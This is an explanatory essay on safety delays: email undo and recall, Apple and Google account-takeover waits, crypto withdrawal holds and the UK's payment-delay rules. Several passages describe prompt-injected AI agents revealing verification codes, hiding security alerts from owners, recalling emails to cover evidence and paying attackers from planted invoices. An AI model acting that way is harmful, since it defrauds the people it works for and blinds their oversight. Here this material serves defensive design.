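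Regretted tweets may spread differently from those in the half-hour sample, which left out tweets that disappeared during the measurement. Their authors probably regretted some of these. A view also means only that Twitter displayed the tweet to someone, who may have scrolled past it.

Email has no public feed, and a recipient may open a message within seconds or days later. An email to one person is either read or unread when the sender tries to recall it. If there is a 20% chance that the recipient opens it within five minutes, and a recall at that point deletes an unread message 90% of the time, the recall has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of keeping the message unread. This assumes that the recipient eventually reads any message that isn't deleted.

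Suppose the same message went to ten people who act independently. The chance that none of them reads it is 0.72 to the tenth power, or about 4%. Even if recall usually works for a single recipient, someone will probably read a salary list sent to a whole department. With a hold, if the employee cancels while the message is still in the outbox, nobody receives it, however many people she addressed it to.

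### When an agent sends the email

An agent often sends email through an API, an interface that lets one program give instructions to another. Nothing in Google's developer documentation indicates that Gmail's undo window applies to email sent this way, though a user who has set the window to thirty seconds may expect it to.

Google's *Method*, the reference page for sending a draft through the Gmail API, describes a call that takes the user's address and the draft and returns the resulting message. It lists no delay setting or cancel command and doesn't mention the undo window. Google's page on sending a new message likewise lists a user and a message as inputs. Google's *Gmail API release notes* have no entry about undo or scheduled sending up to May 2026. This doesn't prove that Gmail sends an agent's mail immediately, but a developer who needs a hold should test for one or build it.

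Even if the undo window did apply, the owner might never see the Undo link. Gmail shows the link in the browser or app where a person clicks Send, but when a program sends the message, the owner may be looking at something else. An agent that operates Gmail through a web browser, clicking Send as a person would, should get the usual five seconds. But the link would appear in the agent's browser window, where it helps only if someone is watching or the agent notices the mistake.

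Microsoft Graph, the API for Outlook and other Microsoft services, can create and send an email in a single call. Microsoft's *Outlook things to know about send mail* explains that most of the work happens after the call has returned. The agent receives the reply "202 Accepted", which Microsoft's reference page says means that the service has accepted the request but may not have finished processing it. If the agent then tells its owner "I've sent it", the email may not have gone out yet.

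Treating this gap as a hold would be a mistake. The reply has an empty body, so the agent gets no identifier it could use to find and stop the message. The gap also lasts only as long as the processing does, so the server's load, rather than a deliberate choice, would set the length of the safeguard.

Developers can have Outlook delay a message, but only indirectly. PnP's *Send a delayed message*, a script shared by a developer community, notes that Graph's mail functions have no dedicated setting for deferring a message. The script instead sets an older Outlook property to the time the message should go out. Neither the script nor Microsoft's *PidTagDeferredSendTime canonical property*, which defines that property, explains how to cancel the message while it waits. Without a way to cancel, a delay can't stop a mistaken message from being sent.

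Outlook reads the property's time as UTC, the international reference time, and sends the message immediately if that time has already passed. Suppose an agent in New York wants a five-minute hold at 10:00 on a summer morning and enters 10:05 without converting it. It is already 14:00 UTC, so the message leaves at once. In Paris, the same mistake would hold the message for about two hours. The script avoids both problems by converting the time to UTC first.

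A safer design keeps the message as a draft until the hold ends. The agent writes the draft, and a separate program tells the owner about it, waits thirty seconds and then sends it. Microsoft's *message send* documents a call that sends an existing draft by its identifier, and Gmail has an equivalent. During the wait, the owner can delete the draft from any device that shows their mailbox. Being able to intervene from a phone would have helped Summer Yue, who could see her agent's mistake on hers but couldn't stop it from there.

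If the separate program crashes during the wait, the message stays in the drafts folder, whereas Gmail still sends the message if the browser crashes. Leaving it unsent is probably better for an agent's mail, provided that somebody eventually checks the folder. Without the timer, the same design becomes a default-cancel rule, as with an approval prompt.

The hold works only if the agent can't send the draft itself. In Graph, sending requires a permission called Mail.Send, which the developer can give to the separate program and withhold from the agent. In Gmail, Google lists the gmail.compose permission, despite its name, among those that allow a program to send a draft. The agent should therefore pass its text to the separate program and have no direct access to the Gmail account.

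Google's more recent tools for agents may make this easier. In April 2026, Google released a preview of a server that connects AI agents to Gmail. The announcement gives creating drafts and labelling messages as examples of what agents can do, but doesn't mention sending email.

An agent might also need to recall a message after sending it. In 2023 Microsoft said it was working on an API through which other mail programs could request recalls. If agents could use it, they would need to check more than the delivery status. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* warns administrators that the delivery log marks a recall message as "Failed" even when the recall succeeded, because the service discards the recall message after processing it. The actual result is in the details of the log entry. An agent that read only the status might report a failure, or keep trying to recall a message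 that no longer exists.

An agent that an attacker has taken over could also use recall to hide evidence. It could email a false instruction to a colleague in accounts, wait for the colleague to act on it and then recall the message. Exchange doesn't notify recipients of a recall unless an administrator has turned notices on, and according to the same Microsoft page, recalls don't appear in the mailbox audit logs. Investigators could still find the message if the mailbox was under a legal hold, and the delivery log would show that a recall took place. But the colleague would have trouble proving what the email had told them to do.

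## Hijacked accounts: the one-hour delay on a stolen iPhone and similar waits

Gmail's undo window lets people correct their own mistakes. But an intruder who has taken over an account wants their orders to go through, and the rightful owner may not know there is anything to cancel. Apple, Google and several cryptocurrency exchanges therefore impose a security delay on sensitive account changes to give the owner time to react.

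### How thieves used the passcode

In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal described thieves who watched people type their iPhone passcodes and then took the phones. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report About Thieves Spying on iPhone Passcodes* (2023) says all the victims interviewed had been out at bars and other public places at night. The passcode was enough to reset the owner's Apple account password. One woman lost access to her Apple account and had about $10,000 taken from her bank account, according to AppleInsider's *If both your iPhone and passcode get stolen, you're in deep trouble*.

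Some owners never regained access to their accounts. According to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report About Thieves Permanently Locking Out iPhone Users* (2023), thieves could set a new Apple recovery key, an optional code for getting back into a locked account, and keep the only copy.

The technology writer Glenn Fleishman describes one version of the theft in *Stolen Device Protection may protect you from accessing your own device*. A stranger offers to take your picture, says the phone is locked and hands it back. While you type the passcode, an accomplice films it from a distance. Other thieves drugged or threatened people until they gave up the code.

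Nobody has a reliable count of victims, and Fleishman says there could have been dozens or thousands. Apple (2025) calls this kind of theft "much more rare" than theft by someone who doesn't know the passcode. In a later article, *Why Stolen Device Protection makes Passwords safer*, Fleishman (2026) also thinks the number is fairly low, because the thief needs the phone, the passcode and enough time to use them before the owner erases the phone remotely. A security delay makes it much harder for the thief to get enough time.

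### One hour between two face scans

Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection in 2024. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes two levels of protection away from familiar places. Using saved passwords or erasing the phone requires a face or fingerprint scan, and the passcode can't be used instead. Changes that could lock the owner out also require a wait. These include changing the Apple account password or the phone's passcode, adding a face or fingerprint, replacing the recovery key and turning off Stolen Device Protection itself.

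Suppose an owner wants to change her Apple account password from a hotel at 22:00:

1. She scans her face, and the phone starts a one-hour timer.
2. At 23:00 the timer ends, but the password stays the same.
3. She scans her face again and can now change the password.

A thief who has only the passcode fails at the first scan, so the one-hour delay gives no extra protection against him. The delay matters when he can get one scan, for example by forcing the owner to look at the phone. He then has to keep her nearby for an hour to get the second scan, which Fleishman thinks is rare. If she gets away at 22:10, she can borrow a friend's phone and mark hers as lost on Apple's website. The thief can't undo that without her face or fingerprint while the phone is away from familiar places.

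This is a default-cancel rule, since the change doesn't happen unless someone passes the second scan. Apple also refuses these changes on its account website, which would otherwise be an obvious way around the rule. But a thief who knows the passcode can still use it to buy things with Apple Pay.

In familiar places, typically home and work, the phone drops these extra requirements and accepts the passcode as before. This spares most owners the wait, because people probably change their passwords at home more often than in bars. But the protection then depends on the phone correctly identifying which places are safe.

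The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) warns that the phone's list of familiar places may include a favourite café, bar or gym, and that users can't see or edit the list. A reader commenting on TidBITS's *Turn On Stolen Device Protection in iOS 17.3* found that his phone had recorded 84 significant locations in two months. He could see only the latest, a restaurant where he had eaten two nights earlier. Apple uses such records to decide which places are familiar, though it doesn't necessarily treat all 84 as safe.

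The opposite error also occurs. Fleishman works from home, yet his phone has more than once failed to recognize it as a familiar location. Owners can avoid both problems by setting the delay to apply everywhere. F-Secure, a security company that tested the feature, recommends this setting, which arrived with iOS 17.4. It is still not the default, and owners who choose it have to wait the hour at home too.

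The protection works only if it was on before the theft. In August 2025 Apple still described it as something users could turn on. By April 2026 iOS 26.4 had turned it on by default for consumers, according to 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices*. Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* doesn't mention the new default in its notes for that release, and Apple's support page says only that the feature "might be turned on by default". Most updated iPhones probably have it on, but owners have to check their settings to be sure.

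### Google's waits and the exchanges' withdrawal holds

Google faces a different problem, because an intruder can take over an account from another country while the owner still has every device. Someone who claims to have lost access can ask Google to recover the account. Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* says that the company may hold such a request for 6 hours to 30 days, depending on how risky it looks. In the meantime, Google alerts the owner's recovery phone and email address, and the owner can deny the request. Google also cancels the request if the owner logs in. If Google decides after the delay that the request came from the owner, it emails a password reset link.

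An intruder might first try to redirect the alerts by replacing the recovery phone number. Google's *Set up recovery options* says that a new number may take up to 7 days to take effect, and that Google may send codes to the old contact details for 7 days after a change. If the intruder replaces the number on Monday, the owner may therefore still be able to receive codes on the old one until the next Monday.

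According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, Google may also ask people who are already signed in for extra proof of identity when they add a forwarding address in Gmail, change a sensitive email filter or let another mail program read the account. The proof has to come from a device or security key registered for at least 7 days. Anyone who can't provide it may have to wait 7 days, after which Google allows the action without proof.

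Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, suspends withdrawals for 24 to 48 hours after a customer changes their password (Binance, 2020). It suspends withdrawals, payments and sales to other users for 48 hours after a reset of two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity required at login besides the password (Binance, 2024). Binance.US, its American counterpart, suspends withdrawals for 48 hours after either change and for 120 hours after a change of email address (Binance.US, *Why can't I withdraw?*).

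The exchanges delay withdrawals because a crypto transfer is usually final. Coinbase's *Unable to send crypto* gives the same reason for its restrictions but specifies no fixed duration. At Binance.US, customers can still trade and deposit during the 48 hours, so the hold has little effect on someone who wasn't planning to withdraw anything.

| What someone does | What has to wait | How long | What happens if the owner does nothing |
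|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an Apple account password on an iPhone away from familiar places | The change | 1 hour | No change without a second scan |
| Asks Google to recover an account | Access to the account | 6 hours to 30 days | Google decides whether to send a reset link |
| Adds a Gmail forwarding address but can't prove their identity | The forwarding address | 7 days | Google allows the change |
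| Resets two-factor authentication at Binance | Withdrawals, payments and sales to other users | 48 hours | Binance allows them again |
| Changes the email address at Binance.US | Withdrawals | 120 hours | Binance.US allows them again |

### Three conditions for stopping an intruder

Where a delay relies on the owner to object, it stops an intruder only if three things are true. An alert has to reach the owner through a channel the intruder doesn't control. The owner needs a credential that can still cancel the change. And they have to use it before the wait ends. The chance of stopping the intruder with a delay of length w is therefore

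a × k × R(w)

Here a is the chance that the alert reaches the owner, k is the chance that the owner can still cancel, and R(w) is the chance that an alerted owner reacts within time w.

As an invented example, suppose a and k are both 90%, and 80% of alerted owners react within a day. A one-day delay then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 65% of takeovers. If the intruder controls the inbox that receives the alerts and only 20% reach the owner, the figure falls to 14%. Even a delay long enough for every alerted owner to react would raise it only to 18%, so a longer wait is a poor fix for a bad alert channel.

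Most people soon notice that their phone is gone, so a stolen iPhone hardly needs an alert. This is probably why an hour can be enough for Apple, while Google may wait for days. A warning sent to the phone would also reach the thief instead of the owner. The same is true of the codes Google sends to an old phone number, so they do little for an owner whose phone was stolen along with its passcode.

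Binance's instructions for resetting two-factor authentication show how an alert could reach the wrong person. If the customer has supplied a new email address and the request goes to manual review, Binance sends the result to the new address. The instructions don't mention a message to the old one. If Binance doesn't send one, an intruder who supplied the new address would receive the result without the owner being notified.

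An owner who sees the alert may still be unable to cancel. The victims of the recovery-key thefts knew that someone had taken their accounts, but the thief had replaced the credential they needed. A user describes a similar case in *Google Cloud and AI Studio takeover*, a post on Google's developer forum. An intruder took over a signed-in session and replaced the password, recovery phone, recovery email and other credentials. The user still had the original passkey, a login credential stored on a device, but says it did not help recover the account. This is one person's unverified report, and Google may see the case differently.

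The power to cancel can also end up with the wrong person. Google cancels a recovery request if the owner logs in during the wait, on the theory that a hijacker made the request. But if a hijacker is already in the account and the real owner is trying to recover it, the hijacker's login might cancel the owner's request. Google keeps the old recovery details usable for a week, which gives it one way to tell the two apart.

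Owners can also be too slow. Someone camping without a signal for a long weekend may miss Binance's entire 48-hour hold, after which the exchange allows withdrawals again. Google's 7-day block on sensitive actions also expires if nobody objects, which lets the intruder proceed. But when Google finds a suspicious sign-in method on an account, it disables the method at once and deletes it unless the owner confirms it within 30 days. Cancelling by default protects an owner who is out of reach, but an owner who added the method and misses the notice loses a legitimate way to sign in.

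### What honest owners pay

Most people who change a password own the account. Suppose one change in a thousand comes from an intruder, a takeover costs $10,000, and a delay prevents 65% of takeovers. The delay then saves an average of 0.001 × $10,000 × 0.65 = $6.50 per change. If the average owner would pay $7 to avoid the wait, the delay costs more than it saves.

An hour's wait may hardly matter at home but be a serious problem at a repair desk. *Mobile*, a help page from the University System of New Hampshire, warns that staff at its walk-up desks can't properly troubleshoot an iPhone while the delay is running. The customer has to wait an hour even to sign out of an account. A Binance customer who changes a password the day before rent is due may be worse off, because Binance won't end the resulting suspension early.

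The scans can fail too. The blog post *Stolen Device Protection May Protect You From Accessing Your Own Device* includes a complaint that if Face ID stops recognising owners, for example after surgery or shaving off a beard, they must erase and restore their phones to regain full access. Apple's page suggests that this is too broad, since the passcode still works in familiar places. But it could be a problem for someone who has applied the protection everywhere, or whose phone doesn't recognise their home.

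Google says it limits its block on sensitive actions to 7 days because legitimate owners sometimes lose a phone or a number. A permanent block would stop more intruders but would also prevent some owners from changing their own settings.

### When the intruder works through an agent

An attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection doesn't need to steal a password. The furniture supplier's agent is already signed in to the company's email, so a login check finds valid credentials.

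Checks for unfamiliar devices or places don't help much either. An agent that works in the owner's browser uses a computer the email provider may have recognized for years, in the owner's usual office. If the supplier's software had an exemption like Apple's for familiar places, it would never delay the agent. The agent still couldn't pass a face scan or answer a prompt on the owner's phone, but it might be able to get an emailed code. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* warns that a hidden instruction in an email could make Anthropic's assistant Claude reveal verification codes for the user's other accounts.

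An agent with access to the owner's inbox could also hide the alert. Suppose the agent tries to forward all incoming mail to an outside address, and the provider holds the change for a day and emails a warning. The agent sees the warning before the owner does. Claude can't permanently delete Gmail messages, according to Engadget, but it can archive them or move them to the trash. The owner might not find the warning for a week and, unlike the victim in the bar, has no missing phone to make them suspicious.

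The alert should go somewhere the agent can't read or write, such as an app on the owner's phone, and the agent shouldn't be able to redirect it. Apple and Google both protect their safeguards by delaying changes to them. Turning off Apple's Stolen Device Protection away from familiar places takes an hour, and a new recovery number at Google may take a week. A hold for agents could likewise delay any change to the alert address and send a warning to the old address in the meantime.

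The supplier still has to decide which actions to hold. Engadget recommends keeping Claude's default setting, which asks the user before sending any email. A security delay can instead apply only when the agent does something new. Some services already do this for people. Google may ask for proof of identity before someone adds a forwarding address. *Temporary Withdrawal Restrictions*, from the smaller crypto exchange Delta Exchange, describes a 48-hour stop on withdrawals after a customer changes their bank details. For the supplier's agent, the natural triggers are a new payee, a new forwarding rule and a first email to an unfamiliar domain (the part of an address after the @ sign).

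A forwarding rule is an especially good candidate for a delay. People rarely create one, so a day's wait inconveniences hardly anyone, and cancelling the rule during that wait protects every email it would have forwarded. When an email goes to a new domain, that single message may do all the damage, so the software has to hold the message itself.

Suppose the agent sends 60 emails a day and 5 go to new domains. Holding only those 5 means the owner gets 5 alerts instead of 60 and is more likely to read them. But the trigger would miss the mistake in the opening example, where the quotation went to the wrong existing client. It would also miss an attack that uses a familiar address, such as a client's hijacked account.

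Google tells people who suspect a hijacking to check their Gmail settings for unfamiliar forwarding, other people with access to the mailbox, and scheduled emails. A message that the attacker scheduled could otherwise go out after the owner regains control.

The supplier's emails to new domains will often be replies to new customers, who may be asking several firms for a price, so an hour's wait could lose a sale. The owner could avoid the delay by confirming the address on their phone and releasing the message early, much as Binance.US ends its hold once the customer confirms the change. But if the confirmation link arrives by email, the agent can click it itself.

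## Bank transfers: the UK's four-day hold and graded holds elsewhere

Google and Apple delay account changes so that the rightful owner can object. The delay doesn't help when the owner wants the change. Banks face this problem with a growing kind of fraud, in which the customer logs in properly, orders the payment and wants it to go through.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into ordering a payment. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), distinguishes two forms. The victim may think they are paying a legitimate payee when a fraudster controls the account, or they may pay for something fraudulent, such as an investment that doesn't exist.

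Suppose a UK customer owes the furniture supplier £8,000 for chairs. A fraudster emails the customer from an address one letter away from the supplier's and says the supplier has changed banks. The customer pays the new account at 13:00 on a Thursday, and the money arrives almost at once. By 13:10 the fraudster has moved it to a second account. The customer finds out two weeks later, when the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

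A slower transfer would have given the bank a night to examine the payment. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), authorised push payment (APP) fraud cost UK victims £459.7 million in 2023, and 98% of it went through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. The memorandum attributes the growth of this fraud to the speed of payments combined with fraudsters' skill.

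Victims can also take a very long time to notice a scam. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that 15% of scams take more than six months to report. These victims are very unlikely to spot the fraud in the first few days, so a short hold would achieve little for them unless the bank detected it.

### The timetable of a held payment

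A UK bank normally has until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 30 October 2024, let it take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the order through fraud or dishonesty. The same rule applies to other payment firms. For the £8,000 payment, the timetable would be:

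1. The bank receives the order on Thursday at 13:00.
2. By the end of Friday, it must have its grounds for suspicion. It must also have told the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them.
3. By the end of Wednesday, the fourth business day after the order, it must pay or refuse.

The Treasury's memorandum describes the extension as up to 72 further hours. Only hours on business days count, so in this example, which includes a weekend, the 72 hours span five calendar days.

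The bank can use the time only to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. The FCA expects the bank to pay as soon as it has resolved its concerns, rather than hold every delayed payment until the fourth day. During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but the customer can't spend it.

If the customer never answers, a bank may reach the end of the fourth day still suspicious but with no new information. Some firms asked the FCA what to do then. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The payment therefore neither proceeds nor is cancelled by default, and someone at the bank has to decide on whatever evidence there is.

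The bank must cover any interest and charges the delay causes its customer, even if it later refuses the payment. The FCA reads this narrowly. If a held transfer makes the customer late in paying a credit card, the bank owes them the late fee, but it owes nothing for a missed investment. The regulations give the recipient no compensation. Payment firms described to the FCA a shop that receives no money, assumes the sale has been cancelled and keeps the goods, then gets the payment days later.

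The power covers sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts. It doesn't cover card payments that the shop starts, or transfers abroad. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out, but consumers and the smallest firms can't.

### Unusual payments and suspicious ones

Under the FCA's guidance, reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis rather than speculation, but the bank doesn't have to know that there was a fraud. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, because even people with very regular habits sometimes act out of character.

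In the example, the customer has never paid this account before, which is unusual but true of every new payee. If the name on the account doesn't match the supplier's, and another bank has reported the account for receiving stolen money, the bank has facts to support a suspicion of fraud.

The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors. Most firms that commented on it wanted it changed or removed. They said it left out important kinds of fraud and would encourage banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others, worried about legitimate payments, wanted to keep it. The FCA dropped the list, which leaves both customers and fraudsters with less idea of what might trigger a hold.

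The Treasury intended the test to stop banks from using the power on whole categories of payments. Some still restrict categories by other means. Firms told Frontier Economics that they block or limit payments to cryptocurrency companies.

The test also matters for payments by AI agents because it requires a fraudster. If the customer's agent reads £800 as £8,000 or picks the wrong payee, nobody has been dishonest, so the bank can't use this power. If text hidden in an invoice makes the agent pay an attacker, the wording seems to fit, but the power applies only to payments the customer has authorised, and it isn't clear that a hijacked agent's order counts as authorised.

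An agent might pay through a payment initiation service, a company that places payment orders with the customer's bank for them. The FCA expects banks to treat these orders like any others unless they have evidence for treating them differently. Firms complained that the service can't cancel a payment while the bank is holding it, and the FCA said it had no power to change that. An agent that detected its mistake on Thursday afternoon might therefore be unable to stop the payment through that service, even with the money still in the account.

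### What the hold has achieved so far

There seem to be no public figures on how often banks use the power, how much fraud it stops or how many legitimate payments it delays. Frontier Economics' evaluation doesn't provide them because the delay rule was outside its terms of reference. Firms also gave Frontier no comparable figures on how many payments they hold or how many of those are legitimate.

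The FCA has told firms to record the grounds, length and outcome of each delay. It planned to collect data through its ordinary supervision at first and consult later on permanent reporting. Before the rule took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed the government's impact assessment in an official opinion, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Committee found the assessment sufficient but thought the plan for monitoring and evaluation could be stronger.

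The government expected the rule to bring a modest net benefit. Its best estimate was £115.5 million over ten years, within a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. That is about £11.6 million a year, or 2.5% of what victims lost to APP fraud in 2023. The estimate is net of costs, so the rule could prevent more fraud than that.

Banks hold more payments than they used to. Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments since 2023. New or changed delays were more common among firms that had not signed an earlier voluntary code on refunding victims (6 of 12) than among those that had (2 of 11).

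Money probably explains the difference. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost equally. Before that, a bank outside the code could often leave the loss with the customer. One such firm feared that the new duty would cost it £15 million to £20 million a year, so it built software to hold and release suspicious payments. It later reported losses about 50% below its forecast. But it had also introduced new detection models, warnings and monitoring of incoming money, so the lower losses can't be attributed to the holds alone.

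The same problem affects the national figures. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a presentation of the findings, reports that scam losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments. The refund duty and the power to delay payments began within 23 days of each other. Frontier Economics credits the refund duty with the fall, partly because fraud fell most at the firms that had the most fraud, but those firms may also have used longer holds the most.

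There is even less evidence about how much holds harm honest customers. One firm said it held more payments when the policy began, but now resolves them faster and stops fewer genuine ones. Another worried about businesses, because a delay can hold up their wage payments or a property purchase. The ombudsman for bank complaints reported relatively few about delays. In a survey for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), people said they would accept slightly slower payments to keep their money safe, but a hold of four business days is more than a slight delay.

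### Why banks don't hold everything

Holding every payment for a day would require no detection software and no judgement about which payments are suspicious, but it would be extremely wasteful.

If 1 in 10,000 payments is fraudulent, a million payments include 100 frauds, and a universal hold delays all million to reach them. Suppose the bank instead holds only the 1% of payments that its software flags, and these include 60% of the frauds. It then holds 10,000 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent. The fraud rate among held payments is 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate among all payments.

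| | Hold everything | Hold the flagged 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Payments held | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds among them | 100 | 60 |
| Honest payments delayed | 999,900 | 9,940 |
| Payments held for each fraud reached | 10,000 | 167 |

The selective hold misses 40 frauds, but it lets 990,000 payments through without delay. The invented fraud rate of 1 in 10,000 is close to the real one, at least by value, since losses are £116 per £1 million, or £1.16 per £10,000.

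A bank can also phone 10,000 customers during the hold, but not a million, so if it held every payment, most would wait without anyone looking at them.

The flag's value can be estimated with the formula from the first section. The average scam payment after the refund duty began was £749, or roughly £750. Suppose a hold stops a fraudulent payment half the time. Holding every payment then saves an average of 0.0001 × £750 × 0.5, or just under 4p, per payment. Holding only flagged payments raises p from 0.01% to 0.6%, so each hold saves £2.25 on average.

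If a five-minute call costs the bank £3 in staff time, a saving of £2.25 means that calling about an average flagged payment loses money, even before counting the customer's inconvenience. For an £8,000 payment with the same 0.6% risk, the saving is £24 and the call is well worth making. The low saving on small payments may be why small purchase scams are so hard to stop. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention for single low-value payments was "almost non-existent", because alerts on them would overwhelm its staff or cause too much trouble for honest customers.

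The calculation probably undervalues early holds. Frontier Economics counts an average of 1.7 payments per scam, so a bank that stops the first payment may also prevent a second.

Much depends on how quickly a bank's flag becomes less accurate as it covers more payments. The first 1% of payments flagged presumably contains the easiest cases, so the next 1% should contain fewer frauds. One firm increased its weekly alerts by 207%, and the value of fraud it prevented rose by 193%. The extra alerts therefore seem to have been nearly as useful as the original ones, though attempted fraud may also have grown.

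### Customers who insist on paying

The example has so far assumed that a hold stops half the frauds it reaches. The actual share depends on the customer, who may be sure that the payment is legitimate.

A victim of APP fraud has made a wrong judgement rather than a slip, so rechecking the payment doesn't help. If the bank asks the furniture customer "Did you mean to send £8,000 to this account?", the customer can truthfully answer yes.

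Firms told Frontier Economics that some customers ignore warnings and refuse to believe they are being scammed, particularly in romance and investment scams, where the fraudster has built trust. A conversation with a person often works best, but it can take several calls, some lasting hours, and some customers still aren't persuaded. One large bank says it now detects 53% of scam payments by value before they complete, after spending £3.6 million on more and better-paid fraud staff, though it may still fail to persuade some of those customers to drop the payment.

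If the bank in the example talks half its deceived customers out of paying, it stops 30 of the 100 frauds. Holding the same payments for longer raises that number only if the bank uses the time to learn something. The best argument for the four days is that the bank can use them to ask the receiving bank about the account, or involve the police, and then tell the customer something they didn't know. The requirement to give reasons also helps, because "this account opened last week" is harder to dismiss than a general warning about fraud.

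The fraudster can use the same four days to tell the customer to expect a call from the bank and what to say. If the bank refuses the payment outright, the customer may just go to another bank, a worry that firms raised with the FCA. The guidance now makes clear that the regulations don't stop a bank from trying to dissuade the customer from paying some other way.

Bank branches have an older version of this safeguard, the Banking Protocol, under which staff call the police if they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, reports 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million saved in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came in to arrange another £15,000 payment while the roofers waited outside in a van. The police arrested the roofers. Banks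 can't look for this kind of physical evidence when a customer pays online.

A payment by an agent might be easier to stop at this point. If a false invoice has fooled the agent, its owner may never have seen the invoice or come to trust the fraudster. When the bank calls to ask about an £8,000 payment to a new account, the owner can say no. This only works if the question reaches the owner rather than an app that the agent operates.

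### Holds in Singapore and the United States

Other countries have chosen different triggers, and some of their holds are much longer.

| Rule | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | To the end of the fourth business day |
| Singapore, new security token | Activation of a digital token that approves transactions | 12 hours without high-risk actions |
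| Singapore, rapid draining | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | Until the customer confirms, or at least 24 hours |
| US, FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting an older or impaired customer | 15 business days, extendable to 55 |

Singapore's rules use triggers that a computer can check. The 12-hour wait resembles the waits after credential changes in the previous section, and it blocks actions such as adding a new payee or raising a transfer limit. The second rule depends on the share of the balance being transferred out. It would catch a thief who empties an account in one afternoon, but someone paying a deposit on a flat could trigger it too. A thief who knows the threshold can also stay below it by taking 45%. The UK test is harder to game, but it depends on each bank's judgement.

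FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, lets a broker hold a customer's withdrawal or securities trade for 15 business days if the broker reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairments prevent them from protecting their own interests. The broker can add 10 business days if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court, bringing the maximum to 55 business days, or eleven weeks.

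An eleven-week hold would be unreasonable for a furniture bill, but it can suit a retirement account, where withdrawals are often less urgent and the loss may be someone's life savings. The suspect may also be a relative who helps manage the money, which takes time to investigate. FINRA's rule requires the broker to notify a contact whom the customer has named in advance, unless that person is the suspect, so that the warning can reach someone outside the exploiter's influence.

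India may go further. In 2026 its central bank proposed delaying the credit of some digital payments. The arithmetic above suggests that the delay's value would depend heavily on how many payments it covered and who checked them during the wait.

### Asking for the money back

Once a payment has settled, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, carries cancellation requests along the same chain of banks as the payment. A bank that still has the money can stop the payment. If the money has already reached the recipient's account, the recipient usually has to agree to return it.

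SEPA, the euro payments scheme, sets deadlines for recalling a payment. The sender's bank has 10 business days to request a recall for a duplicate or a technical error, and 13 months for fraud. The receiving bank then has 15 business days to reply, and it may refuse. These deadlines require the receiving bank to answer, but they don't keep the money in the account in the meantime.

UK figures suggest that little of the money remains to be returned. Sending banks told Frontier Economics that receiving banks had returned money worth 16% of the value of scam claims, and at least some of the money in 28% of cases. Large signatories of the earlier refund code got back 19% by value, while small firms got back 5% to 6%. The larger firms may have been quicker to detect the fraud and contact the receiving bank, though the data can't show this.

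Brazil built a return mechanism into Pix, its instant payment system. The victim reports the fraud to their bank, and the receiving bank blocks whatever money is left in the account while the two banks investigate. If they agree that it was fraud, the victim gets the blocked money back. If the fraudster forwards the money within minutes, there is nothing left in that account to block. Brazil has since extended the mechanism to follow money into later accounts.

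Receiving banks can sometimes hold a payment after the sender's bank has released it, which gives a second chance to stop it. In the UK, they normally have to make incoming money available immediately, but the FCA accepts a delay where releasing it would break money-laundering law. Many firms told Frontier Economics that they now freeze suspicious incoming payments, and some trace the money through mule accounts, which criminals use to pass it on. Freezes can also harm people who did nothing wrong. One consumer organisation described a victim whose account was frozen even though they could hardly leave home and relied on online banking.

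Most UK victims get money back, but it comes from the banks rather than the thief. PSR (2026) reports that victims recovered 88% of the money lost in eligible cases between October 2024 and March 2026, or £316 million. Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% for all confirmed APP fraud, including cases outside the rules. In the first section's terms, this is compensation, because the customer is repaid but the fraudster still has the £8,000. UK Finance makes the same point when it argues that refunds don't stop fraud.

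### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Recalls can fail even when the sender's mistake is obvious, the recipients are well-known firms and nobody has hidden the money. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the principal three years early.

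Citibank's software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a full repayment and diverted the principal to an internal account. The diversion required settings in three fields, but staff filled in only one. Three people approved the payment in turn, all believing that the principal would stay inside the bank. Because they shared this mistake about the software, the second and third approvals added little protection.

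Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others, holding about $500 million, refused because Revlon did owe them the money and was in financial trouble. In February 2021 a federal court in New York let them keep it. New York law allows a creditor to keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake, and the judge found that the lenders had believed the repayment was intentional.

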